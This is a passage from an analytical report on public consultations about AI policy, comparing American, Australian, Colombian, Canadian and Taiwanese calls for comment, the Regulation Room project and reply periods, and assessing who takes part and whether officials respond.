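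Individuals made up a much larger share of replies to the American call than to the Australian one, but the mix of organisations was similar. With individuals left out, firms and trade associations made up 46% of the American replies and 48% of the Australian ones, and non-profit groups made up 20% and 23%. The Australian figures omit 63 of the 510 submissions because some respondents asked for confidentiality. If these came mostly from companies, the Australian business share would be higher.

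### What the organisers did differently

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days open | 36 | 64 | 8 |
| Publicity | Speeches at Washington think tanks and an official notice | Government website and 12 events | Website, social media and invitations to state bodies |
| Background material | Definitions, legal authority and context in the notice | Discussion paper with links to related documents | Draft roadmap, not attached to the call |
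| Form of reply | Nine questions with 52 sub-questions, answered online, by mail or by phone | Written submissions online | Google Form, including personal questions |
| Feedback | Report that mentions the call without explaining its effect | Interim response that matched concerns to measures | Final roadmap six days after closing |

Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the call opened and announced the call on social media only five days before it closed. One respondent had trouble finding the draft. A volunteer with five hours a week would have had less than six hours in total. Academics sent more than twice as many replies as companies, so short deadlines do not always favour industry. The ministry had already consulted both academics and industry leaders, and people who knew the project may have been readier to answer. Such a short deadline seems to favour people already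 connected with the organiser, who in a science ministry's case are researchers.

Australia's department did the most to reach people. It held a virtual town hall with 345 participants, three ministerial roundtables with 64, and eight other roundtables with 140. The 549 attendances exceeded the number of written submissions, though some people may have come to several events. The department did not publish attendees' names, so nobody can check whether the events brought in different groups. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that interest also came from a royal commission's report, released during the call, on "Robodebt", an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

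The American agency made little effort to reach people beyond its usual audience, and its questions were daunting. Most respondents answered only a few of them, and some seemed confused by how many there were. Even so, individuals sent three quarters of the comments. The anonymous comments strongly favoured open AI systems, so an existing community of enthusiasts may have publicised the call.

The three governments also gave respondents very different feedback. On 21 March 2024 the head of the NTIA told a Washington audience that the agency had "listened to concerns" from the consultation, which would stay open for six more days. The agency's report that July did not explain how the comments had shaped its conclusions. Colombia's ministry wrote that citizens had improved the roadmap, but Aaronson and Moreno found the draft's structure and content intact and saw no indication of what had changed.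 Australia's department took more than five months to reply. It responded to particular submissions, including ones from the American company Salesforce and an anonymous individual. It also set up a temporary expert group after respondents called for specialist oversight.

Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless place all three governments at the same point on a scale of public participation. They judge that each informed people, consulted them and acknowledged what they said, but that none was responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, whose expert group is a plausible case of influence.

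### Length and subject

Of the three calls, Australia's was the longest and drew the most responses, while Colombia's was the shortest and drew the fewest. But the calls differed in nearly everything else, and other AI consultations don't fit the pattern. In November 2024, the British science ministry (DSIT) opened a 12-week consultation on a tool that helps companies check how they manage AI. The consultation had 16 questions and accepted replies by online survey or email, according to DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool government response*. DSIT's summary page, *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, records only 65 responses, from businesses, trade associations, professional bodies and academics, among others.

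The White House received about 155 times as many responses in less than half the time. Canada's 30-day call on its AI strategy drew more than 11,000 participants, according to its innovation ministry, ISED. Britain's ten-week consultation on copyright and AI drew about as many responses. All three were about policies that many people, especially artists, thought would affect their work. Few people outside a compliance department would have an opinion on a self-assessment tool. Australia's later call on mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI drew more than 300 submissions, which puts it in between, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Published responses*.

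The length of the consultation period may still affect who manages to write a detailed response, but a count of responses does not measure this.

### A technical call in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took comments on the security of AI agents for 60 days, from 8 January to 9 March 2026. AI agents are systems that can act by themselves, such as by running code or making purchases. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* addressed the call to industry, academia and the security community. The Federal Register notice (2026) asked for concrete examples, case studies and recommendations based on experience of building and running agents.

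More than 930 organisations and individuals replied, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted just over 80 substantive filings and listed most of them by name. Of the roughly 70 respondents listed, about 40 are companies, from Google and Microsoft to small security firms, about a dozen are trade associations, and five are university research groups. The list includes one American regulator, California's privacy agency, but no trade union or consumer group. Wallsten and Oh Lam chose filings they considered noteworthy, so unions or consumer groups may have replied without being listed.

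The skew towards business is much stronger than in the Australian or American calls of 2023 and 2024, despite a 60-day deadline. The call's audience and questions probably explain most of the difference, since people who have never run an AI agent have no case studies to submit. Businesses wanted different things, however. Several companies promoted their own systems for giving agents verifiable identities, and Wallsten and Oh Lam note that whichever design NIST adopts could become a barrier to everyone else. Only one respondent, an association of app developers, warned directly that standards designed around the largest companies could shut out small developers.

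NIST published a summary of the responses within about ten weeks. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that AI agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage people from adopting agents, and that established security practices will need adapting. "Commenters widely agreed" fairly describes the people who replied, but most of them build, sell or secure the technology.

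### Who brings evidence

Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 calls on AI at ten US federal agencies, then removed the 10,452 that were shorter than two pages. Individuals had sent 8,327 of the removed comments, which made them the source of at least 60% of the original total. Nearly all the other removed comments were form letters. After further removals, 2,664 comments remained, and businesses were the largest group, with 709 (27%). The two-page minimum alone changed which group appeared to dominate AI consultations.

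The researchers then counted the sources that each comment cited. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. These findings do not fit the worry that companies will overwhelm officials writing AI rules with technical material, a tactic that the law scholar Wendy Wagner has called "information capture".

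This evidence covers only citations, which are one part of what makes a comment persuasive. A developer's most useful information may be about how its own system behaves, which it can describe without citing anything. Companies may also leave the legal work to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of the firms. The researchers did not check what each source was cited for, so a long list of references could come from a careful survey of the research or from a search for sources that support the commenter's position.

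Many organisations cited their own work, but just 38 of the 779 that Tran and colleagues examined accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Only ten of the 38 were businesses; the others were 13 civil society groups, nine universities and six trade associations. Many of the 40 calls have not led to any regulation, and the researchers could not test whether officials gave more weight to the comments with the most evidence.

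## What did Canada's 30-day consultation on AI show?

In October 2025 the Canadian government gave the public a month to say how it should renew its national AI strategy. Critics objected to the deadline, the questions and the advisers, and later to how officials processed the replies. The government published the advisers' reports and the replies, without names, so outsiders could check several of these objections.

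### The national sprint

Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, announced what he called a "national sprint" on 26 September 2025, five days before it began. The innovation ministry, ISED, would run an online survey open to anyone from 1 to 31 October. Members of an expert task force would consult their own networks and report in November.

*Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), ISED's summary of what it heard, includes the survey's 26 questions. They covered eight topics: research, adoption, commercialisation, scaling up companies, safety and trust, education, infrastructure and security. Respondents answered in their own words. The volunteer with five hours a week would have had about 22 hours to respond, or 50 minutes per question.

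The task force had 26 members at its launch, according to the University of Waterloo's *Dean Mary Wells named to high-profile task force on AI* (2025). Only three were to work on safety and public trust. Law professor Teresa Scassa pointed this out in *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy* within days of the announcement, and noted that the task force had no experts on labour or the environment. She called the sprint "a mad rush to a largely predetermined conclusion".

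The government later added two members to the task force. Scassa recounts in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that Black scholars wrote to the minister and the prime minister because nobody on the task force was Black, and that the government then hurriedly appointed a Black law student. The other addition was probably a researcher from the Canadian Union of Public Employees, since Scassa had found no labour expert on the first list. The table sorts the final 28 members by the first job given for each in ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*.

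| Where members came from | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies, investors and business groups | 14 |
| Universities | 7 |
| Non-profit organisations and think tanks | 5 |
| Trade union | 1 |
| Student | 1 |

A few members would fit in two rows, such as a professor who also founded a programme for start-ups. However they are sorted, business had about half the seats, and no member came from a human rights, civil liberties or environmental organisation.

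### The open letter

A week before the survey closed, Mckelvey (2025) asked colleagues on an academic mailing list to sign a protest letter (*Public opposition to 30 AI Sprint / People's Consultation on AI*). More than 160 organisations and individuals signed *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy* (2025), and by the following March it had 275 signatories.

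The signatories wanted the government to move the deadline to 2 February 2026, which would have given the public about four months. They argued that people, particularly those in groups with few resources, need more than thirty days to weigh AI's uses against its human, environmental and democratic costs. To show how much there was to consider, they listed ten kinds of harm, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and data centres' water use.

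They also asked for a new task force that better represented the people AI has harmed, and for a new survey. They objected to the existing survey's "leading language" and to the priority it gave to business. In the meantime they refused to take part, because they believed the government had already decided and wanted their replies to make the decision look legitimate.

ISED did not meet the signatories' demands on the deadline or the survey. Only a week remained when the letter began to circulate. ISED still had time to announce an extension, but a new survey would have raised the awkward question of what to do with the replies it already had. The task force's two extra members fell well short of what the signatories wanted.

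The government was separately consulting provinces, national Indigenous organisations, and privacy, human rights and disability groups, according to ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a set of briefing notes for Solomon. The government expected their input in the first half of November, so these groups had up to two weeks more than the public. The notes do not name the privacy, human rights or disability groups.

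Some signatories also contributed. The digital rights group OpenMedia signed the letter but sent ministers written advice on 5 November. Fung explains in *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that OpenMedia could do so quickly because it had surveyed its supporters in August and received 3,020 responses. Industry groups that regularly respond to consultations also had material ready. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association based in Washington, replied in October with a paper that cited its earlier comments to the American standards agency NIST.

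### Do the questions lead?

Some of the consultation's questions assumed a particular policy. Under the heading on scaling up companies, ISED asked, "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" (Own the Podium is a Canadian programme for winning Olympic medals.) Anyone who answers directly accepts that Canada should have national AI champions and that the government should support them.

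ISED also asked how Canada could "build public trust in AI technologies while addressing the risks they present". This question is harder to classify because it mentions risks but treats low trust as the problem to solve. Someone who thinks Canadians are right to distrust AI would have to begin by disputing its premise.

The security section opens with "What are the emerging security risks associated with AI", which is not a leading question, though it covers only security risks.

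Three of the 26 questions ask directly about risks, threats or limitations, and four more contain words like "ethically", "responsible" or "trustworthy". None mentions privacy, copyright, climate or jobs lost to AI, and none asks whether Canada should adopt AI more slowly. The hints under the questions could narrow the focus further. The Canadian Bar Association's *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reproduces one in which ISED suggested "first-mover advantage" as a topic, under a question about where Canadian research could lead the world.

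The critics were therefore largely right about the framing. But Canadian respondents had a blank box for every answer, unlike the people in the British and European consultations who had to choose among fixed options. The Canadians could also skip questions, and most evidently did, since ISED counted 64,600 answers from 11,300 people, an average of fewer than six each.

### Who answered

About 83% of respondents wrote as individuals and 17% for an organisation. Asked to describe themselves, 52% chose "interested Canadians", 19% business, 13% academia or research, 4% government, 3% industry associations, 2% privacy or law, and almost 6% other groups. Many who chose business must have replied in a personal capacity, since business and industry associations together made up 22% of respondents, more than the 17% who wrote for any organisation.

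The stakeholder diversity index is about 3.0 for these seven groups and 2.9 for the task force, based on the five groups in the table. By this measure, the consultation and the task force were about equally varied, although the largest group was the public in the consultation and business on the task force.

ISED knows less about its respondents than its publicity suggests. Its web page about the results, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, shows technology as the largest sector, with 35%. But only 1,860 people named a sector, and the 645 in technology were less than 6% of all participants. About 3,100 people gave a location, and 7.6% of them were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population. If the people who gave a location were typical of all participants, this is a clear sign of participation bias, but nobody can check whether they were.

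### Did harms appear in the replies?

Concerns about AI appeared under all eight headings of ISED's summary. Respondents worried about bias, privacy, job losses, misinformation and an AI investment bubble, and many wanted strict regulation of generative AI, with penalties. Environmental concerns came up under seven of the eight headings, though ISED had not asked about them. On infrastructure, for example, ISED asked what was holding AI back, and many people wrote about the energy and water that data centres use.

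ISED did not publish how many people held each view. For *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, journalists at the Canadian technology news site BetaKit searched the replies for lists of keywords. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Environmental harm came up in 27% and productivity in 21%.

These numbers are rough because respondents may have used words such as "ethical", "industry" and "investment" only to repeat a question. "Environment" may also refer to the "business enabling environment" that one question asked about. Still, such repetition alone could hardly explain why harms came up in a third of the entries.

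Respondents raised harms despite the survey's framing, but the framing may have reduced how often they did. The boycott probably did too. If all 3,020 respondents to OpenMedia's survey had also answered ISED's, and none had already done so, they would have made up about a fifth of ISED's respondents.

### Four language models and one summary

ISED used language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the answers into themes, and did the same with the task force's 32 reports. Staff reviewed the work at several stages and concluded that the system put at least 90% of answers in the right category. If the true figure was exactly 90%, about 6,500 answers would have been in the wrong category. ISED estimated that using the models was months faster than traditional methods. It also took some of the summary's wording directly from the models.

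In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost objected that ISED had not published its prompts, its criteria or how its reviewers had checked the results. Respondents could not opt out of having AI process their answers, and three of the four models came from American companies, although the consultation was partly about reducing Canada's dependence on foreign technology. The 90% figure doesn't show whether the themes were the right ones. Najera and colleagues' comparison of four models showed how much lists of themes can differ even when models agree on who supports or opposes a proposal.

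Critics also objected to the summary's tone. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) compared ISED's account of the task force reports with summaries he had generated with two AI tools. He found that the experts had been much blunter than ISED's account suggested. They blamed slow procurement and funding decisions for holding companies back, and some thought grants shielded firms from competition. Some wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and disadvantage Canadian firms. Geist argued that these disagreements largely disappear in ISED's version.

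Scassa found that the summary similarly softened what the public had written. In the body of the summary, respondents call for "meaningful regulation" and penalties. In the conclusion, ISED reports a "general consensus" in favour of certification standards, independent audits and AI literacy. Scassa regards these as mostly voluntary tools, conveniently close to where the government was already heading. This reading fits most of the conclusion, though ISED kept a call for strict liability laws in the passage on security.

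Geist's comparison is weakened by the fact that he compared one set of AI summaries with another. But his reading and Scassa's together are evidence against the idea that ISED simply tilted the summary towards industry. The summary softened both the experts' warnings about overregulation and the public's demands for more regulation. Officials who have to write a strategy may prefer both sides to sound as if they agree. Scassa also credits ISED with publishing the data promptly, which let critics check it without first filing access-to-information requests.

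### The People's Consultation

On 21 January 2026 some of the letter's supporters opened their own call, the People's Consultation on AI. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), one of the organisations involved, complained in *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026) that the government was having AI, instead of officials, assess the replies to its consultation. By ISED's account, it used both. The organisers extended their deadline from 15 March to 23 March, so the call lasted two months. They provided background material, optional questions for different levels of knowledge, and a guide to holding local discussions and sending in the results.

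It received 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Several were about lost jobs and income. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association recommended mandatory human rights assessments for AI in the public sector, and another group suggested taxing corporations that gain from adopting AI. ICLMG (2026) wrote about surveillance. Some referred to a recent mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because OpenAI had earlier closed the attacker's ChatGPT account without telling the police.

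The organisers sent the submissions to the prime minister on 30 March without drawing a joint conclusion. In the covering email, the lawyer Cynthia Khoo asked the government to consider them in future laws and to confirm receipt. Marita (2026), who forwarded the email to a group that had held one of 12 local discussions, had looked through some of the other submissions and found that many raised similar issues: regulation, the environment, privacy and copyright.

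ISED's summary also covered those issues, so the People's Consultation added detail and specific proposals more than new subjects. Its size is weak evidence of demand for a longer call, because ISED had government publicity and could offer people a chance to influence a decision, whereas people who wrote to the People's Consultation knew that officials had no obligation to read it.

### What the strategy kept

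The government published its strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. In ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Solomon writes that the strategy reflects the voices of the people who responded. The first of its six pillars is protecting Canadians from AI's risks, through measures including privacy and online safety laws. The government calls trust the strategy's "north star".

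That is more attention to harm than the critics had expected. But the government values trust largely because it leads people to use AI: "For Canadians to benefit from AI, they must first learn to use it." It aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. As the critics had predicted, it stayed committed to rapid adoption whatever people told it.

The replies' influence on the first pillar is harder to judge. In early December, while officials were still reviewing submissions, Solomon's briefing notes described data protection and privacy as a key focus for regulation. The replies are more likely to have influenced the strategy on transparency. Respondents had asked for clear disclosure of AI use, the strategy promises more transparency, and in July ISED opened a consultation on how to achieve it. But many governments were considering such rules by then, and the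 same survey section had asked what regulations were needed.

After the strategy came out, the task force completed its mandate and the prime minister set up a National Council on AI. In October 2026, AI by All published *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, which again asked for permanent seats for civil society and Indigenous peoples.

### The case for haste

Solomon said that Canada needed to "update and move quickly", Medicine Hat News (2025) reported. The government had last updated its strategy in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It also worried about falling behind. Only about 8% of Canada's small and medium-sized businesses had adopted AI, compared with 26% in Germany, and ministers argued that the countries leading in AI would set the terms of trade for the rest. Geist found that the task force's experts also thought speed mattered and criticized the government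 for being slow.

Despite the short consultation, the strategy appeared five months after the government's target of the end of 2025. With hindsight, the government might have been able to accept the letter's proposed deadline of 2 February. ISED took about three months to summarize the October replies. At the same pace, a summary begun on 2 February would have been ready in early May, a month before the strategy appeared. That would have left little time for drafting, and in October nobody in the government was planning on a delay.

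The record turnout doesn't show that 30 days was enough, either. ISED had never received so many responses to a consultation, but AI was an unusually prominent subject, and Scassa asks how many more people would have replied with more time. The general evidence on deadlines suggests that the increase might have been modest. The absences don't settle the question either, because Khoo's email gives two reasons for them, a lack of capacity and protest. A longer deadline would have helped people who lacked capacity, but some of the protesters also objected to the survey and the task force.

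The closest comparison is the transparency consultation, which ran for two months, from 23 July to 23 September 2026. According to ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), it came with a discussion paper on five specific areas, and people could answer a survey or send a written submission. OpenMedia (2026) took part this time. But the subject was narrower, the background material was better and the consultation ran through the summer, so any difference in who replied could have several causes. Extending the 2025 consultation would have allowed a cleaner test, because ISED could have compared the people who answered in October with those who answered in the extra weeks, on the same 26 questions.

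## Which changes to consultation design widen participation?

Critics of Canada's consultation asked for more time, fairer questions and a different set of advisers. In Norway, longer calls and more invitations were associated with modest increases in participation, and neutral questions mostly matter to people who would have answered anyway. These changes leave other problems unsolved. Ten thousand more form letters won't help if officials never hear from the truck drivers a rule could put out of business, and officials may still ignore a detailed letter from a driver who does respond.

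| Remedy | How it should work | What it mainly changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer calls, more invitations | More people hear about the call and have time to answer | Number of respondents | Delay |
| Plain-language summaries with moderators | Newcomers can understand a proposal and learn what officials can use | Which groups take part | Skilled staff time |
| Payment for small groups | Groups can afford to prepare a response | Which groups take part | Money |
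| Randomly selected panel | The organiser approaches people who would not have volunteered | Which people take part | Weeks of preparation |
| Reply period | Respondents check each other's claims | Quality of the evidence | A few weeks |
| Published replies | Officials have to explain what they did with the comments | How officials respond | Staff time and delay |

### Regulation Room

In 2009 researchers at Cornell University began Regulation Room, a project with the US Department of Transportation. On its website, people could read about a proposed rule in plain language and discuss it with help from moderators. The researchers picked rules that would affect people who seldom comment. One would have made most trucking companies install electronic recorders to track drivers' hours, and more than 95% of the companies that would have to pay were small businesses.

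Farina and Newhart (2013), in *Rulemaking 2.0*, argue that Olson's theory of collective action can't fully explain why such people stay silent. The theory predicts silence when each person has little to lose, but many truckers on the site thought the recorders would drive small companies out of business. Farina and Newhart instead blame ignorance of the proposal and of how commenting works, along with the length of the documents. The notice for the recorder rule was 95 manuscript pages long, and its cost-benefit analysis was more than 170.

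Before each call opened, the team worked out where affected people got their news and contacted associations, bloggers and trade publications. It then condensed the notice into six to ten short posts, with links to the full text. Users attached each comment to a particular section of a post, and that section appeared beside the comment as they typed. Law students moderated the discussion, asking people for details or pointing them to facts they had missed, without taking a side. The team chose not to let users vote on the proposal.

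Farina, Heidt and colleagues (2012), in *RegulationRoom*, report the results for the first three rules.

| Proposed rule | Days open | Visitors | People who commented | Comments | Registered users new to rulemaking, or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on texting by commercial drivers | 34 | 3,665 | 18 | 32 | 98% |
| Airline passengers' rights | 110 | 19,320 | 348 | 931 | 94.5% |
| Electronic recorders in trucks | 106 | 5,328 | 68 | 235 | 74% |

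The site clearly reached newcomers, but not many of them. Fewer than 2% of visitors commented on any of the three rules, and the researchers acknowledge that they had hoped for more. More than 800,000 drivers risked losing their licences under the texting rule. To explain its low turnout, the team noted the unusually short comment period, but mainly blamed an announcement six weeks before the call opened, when the transportation secretary said the department had just banned texting under existing rules. The announcement led to more than 1,500 online stories and blog posts. The call for comments led to fewer than a third as many, presumably because most people thought the matter was settled.

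A strong personal stake raised turnout more than the design of the site did. In the airline rule, the department mentioned that it might restrict peanuts on planes, and people with peanut allergies spread the word on Facebook. That topic drew as many comments as all the others combined. Only 44% of those who commented on it also commented on something else, compared with 68% of the other commenters.

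The case for Regulation Room therefore depends on what the newcomers contributed. Truckers explained that drivers exceed their legal hours partly because large carriers pay by the mile and because shippers keep them waiting at loading docks. Prominent disability organisations supported accessible check-in machines at airports, but some disabled travellers preferred help from staff and feared the machines would lead to fewer of them.

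In a later project with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, borrowers described how lenders had refused to restructure their mortgages because of calculation errors that the borrowers discovered too late. The proposed rule did not require lenders to disclose those calculations, but the final rule did. The borrowers may have influenced this change, although other commenters could have made the same point.

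Moderation also seemed to work. Between 60% and 70% of the moderators' requests for more information or discussion got an answer, from the person they asked or from someone else. There was no unmoderated version of the site to compare this with.

Farina and Newhart recommend the approach only for carefully selected rules because it takes so much staff time. They also failed to change how large companies comment. Of the thousands of comments on five rules, only a handful came from people who said they worked for a large regulated company or a national association. These organisations preferred to send long letters at the end of the comment period, when they could already read what the truckers had written. Richard Cordray, then director of the consumer bureau, nevertheless told a conference of rule writers that his agency was "finding it worth the effort", according to a Regulation Room presentation.

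In *Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (Farina, Newhart and Heidt, 2013), the Cornell group also questioned whether more participation leads to better policy. Michael Halpern of the Union of Concerned Scientists disagreed with the group's focus on what helps the officials who write rules. In *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (2014), he argued that someone who sends a form letter today may speak at a hearing next year, and that a large number of comments warns political appointees that people are watching them, so numbers have some value even when the letters contain nothing new. Judge-Lord's finding that campaigns did little to change final rules is compatible with this, because the benefits Halpern describes may appear later or in rules that officials leave alone.

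### Paying people to take part

Plain language saves people effort, but they still have to find the time to take part. American law already allows agencies to pay some participants in negotiated rulemaking, where representatives of the affected interests help to draft a proposal. Farina and Newhart note that an agency may do this if a party cannot afford to take part and the agency needs that party to represent an interest adequately.

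In the earlier example of Olson's theory, a campaign group stayed silent because it expected to gain only $10,000 from a comment that would cost $20,000. A grant of slightly more than $10,000 would make the comment worthwhile for the group, and would be small compared with the $20 million at stake for the public. But the official who awards the grant might choose friendly groups, and a group that hopes for another grant might soften its criticism.

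There is much less evidence on paying participants than on moderated discussion. The AI Office paid none of the participants in the EU's code of practice for AI models, so nobody can tell who would have stayed involved if paid.

### Letting respondents answer each other

A reply period gives people extra time to respond to other comments after the main deadline. American agencies seldom offer one. Balla searched the Federal Register from January 2008 to January 2011 and found only 70 documents that offered one, including a few duplicates. More than half came from the FCC, and only ten agencies had used reply periods. Most lasted one or two weeks.

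Balla closely studied the FCC's 2010 proposal on the fees it charges the companies it regulates. People had eight days to comment and another seven to reply, and the FCC received nine comments and five replies. The telecoms company Global Crossing asked for a limit on the fees for operators of undersea cables. Verizon and Qwest opposed this in their replies, comparing the fees with those for land and satellite services, and the FCC sided with them. Another person replied to agree with an earlier commenter that the fees weighed too heavily on small broadcasters.

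There were five replies in all, so the extra week can't have brought in many new people. But it let competitors check a claim that FCC staff would otherwise have had to check alone. FCC officials told Balla that commenters also make fewer extreme demands when they know others can answer. Those officials run the system, so they may see it favourably, but the reasoning is plausible.

Reply periods take time and staff effort, and some of Balla's interviewees thought them pointless when nobody disagrees or when no compromise is possible. The Department of Transportation sent its agencies a memo encouraging them to use reply periods, but the memo made little difference, partly because officials were in a hurry to finish their rules.

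People can only reply to comments they have seen. In 2009 the US Copyright Office set the same closing date for comments and replies, leaving no time to answer anything that arrived on the last day. Balla checked 355 comments on Department of Transportation rules and found that the median comment appeared online three days after submission. At that pace, a one-week reply period would leave four days to read and reply to comments filed at the deadline. A volunteer with five hours a week would have about three hours to answer what trade associations had filed. A short reply period therefore mostly helps people who are already well organised.

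### A randomly selected panel in Taiwan

Open calls depend on people coming forward, whereas the organiser of a citizen panel contacts people at random and selects a group that resembles the population. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs tried this on 23 March 2024 with an online assembly about how large platforms should use AI to deal with false information. The ministry commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which worked with Stanford University. They used deliberative polling, in which organisers survey people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again.

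The details come from the ministry's own account, *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random mobile numbers and got 1,760 valid responses, a rate of 0.9%. From these they chose people to match the population by sex, age and region. They also recruited some digital professionals directly. The 447 participants met for an afternoon in 44 groups of about ten. Twelve of the groups consisted of people with digital jobs.

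Before the group discussions, participants received a handbook, reviewed by seven experts, that gave arguments for and against each proposal. In the groups, software managed speaking time and encouraged quieter members to talk. Eight experts then answered questions that the groups had chosen. Preparation took at least six weeks, since the expert committee had met on 6 February.

Random invitations did not produce a representative panel, because people still decided whether to reply. More than a third of participants had a graduate degree, a far higher share than among Taiwanese adults generally, and only 12% had no education beyond secondary school. The organisers had wanted people who use a computer or the internet at work to make up about half the panel, but they made up 93%. Nobody from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part.

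The table shows support for some of the main proposals. The figures for support before the discussion are calculated from the changes the ministry reported.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should take primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should take primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should impose large fines on platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
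| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until someone has reviewed and corrected them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Support for disclosing algorithms fell by 27.5 points, while no other proposal lost as many as ten. Officials would have learned from an ordinary survey that five in six people wanted disclosure, but not that this view might change after an afternoon's discussion. However, the analysis only compares participants' views before and after, so it can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the handbook or the experts.

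The assembly did not settle its main question, whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision. The survey asked about platforms and the government separately, and more than 85% agreed that each should have primary responsibility. Participants' trust in the ministry also rose by about nine points after the event. That increase benefits the ministry, which commissioned the assembly, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the recommendations.

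### What Taiwan's officials adopted

The ministry said the participants' views would provide "important references" for AI policy. On 17 April it met large international technology companies, which were positive about submitting their language models to its AI evaluation centre. Almost 88% of participants had wanted the centre to test models for information integrity.

The more significant step was a law against fraud. The cabinet approved the bill on 9 May, less than seven weeks after the assembly, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). The legislature passed it on 12 July (Tseng and Yang, *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*), and it took effect on 31 July. Large advertising platforms must verify their advertisers' identities, write a fraud prevention plan and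 report on it every year, as Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains. The draft also required clear disclosure when an advertisement used AI-generated images of a person.

Under the ministry's rules, a platform could be fined up to NT$25 million (about US$780,000) if it leaves a fraudulent advertisement up for more than 24 hours after the government reports it, according to the Taipei Times (2024). In July 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$15 million over 23 cases of incomplete information about advertisers (TRT World, *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency*, 2025).

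Labels and fines both had strong support in the assembly, but this is weak evidence that the assembly influenced the law. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs writes only that the results "correspond to" the draft law. The law is about scams, a narrower subject than information integrity, and officials had probably started drafting it before March. Support for both measures was also around 90% before participants had discussed them, so the cabinet could have learned the same thing from a poll. When the ministry wrote the enforcement rules, it used an ordinary 30-day notice period.

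The panel involved far fewer people than an open call on a prominent subject, such as Canada's, but it brought in a different group, most of whom would probably never have looked for a consultation to answer.

### Making officials answer

None of these remedies obliges officials to do anything with what they hear, and outside notice and comment many governments promise only a summary.

A published reply works best when it is specific enough for outsiders to check. Australia's interim response on AI was that specific, while Colombia's ministry said only that comments had improved its roadmap. When Aaronson and Moreno asked how, the ministry replied by email that staff had incorporated relevant contributions. It listed the broad areas they concerned but did not identify any change.

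People have reason to be sceptical of such assurances. Aaronson and Moreno report that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, found that on average only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a public consultation. Farina and Newhart argue that newcomers will not put in the effort unless their comments count in the decision. Publishing replies might therefore raise turnout in later consultations, but nobody seems to have tested this.

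Detailed replies take a lot of work. The EPA's explanation of its recent soot standard ran to 200 pages, although the law calls for a "concise general statement". Caputo argues that decades of accumulated procedures like this have made government slow and hard for the public to understand, which defeats part of their purpose. Australia's approach takes less work because officials answer groups of concerns instead of every argument that might come up in court, but it still took more than five months.

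### The American reforms of 2023

The Biden administration tried to make several of these changes across the government. In April 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14094, which called for "equitable and meaningful participation" by the people a rule affects, including underserved communities. That July the White House office that reviews regulations told agencies to involve the public before they publish a proposal, and to revise any policies on private contacts that hindered this. Industry had accounted for most of the discussion at that early stage of the EPA's air-toxics rules.

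The office also made it easier for the public to request meetings about rules under review, and ran training sessions on how to comment, including one with live translation into Spanish, Mandarin and American Sign Language. In autumn 2024 the administration asked for views on a draft memo about public participation and on an outline of a toolkit for agencies. The toolkit was to include the topic of paying participants.

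President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, along with many of Biden's other orders. Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly because neither step needs a vote in Congress. In May 2025, Holm and Goodwin thought it was unclear whether the new administration would ever finish the memo or the toolkit.

The order lasted about 21 months. Balla cites research that EPA rules take more than 1,000 days on average, or about 33 months. An average EPA rule begun the day Biden signed the order would still have been a year from completion when Trump revoked it, so researchers had little chance to measure whether the reforms changed who took part.

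## Are AI rules less legitimate when consultation is skewed?

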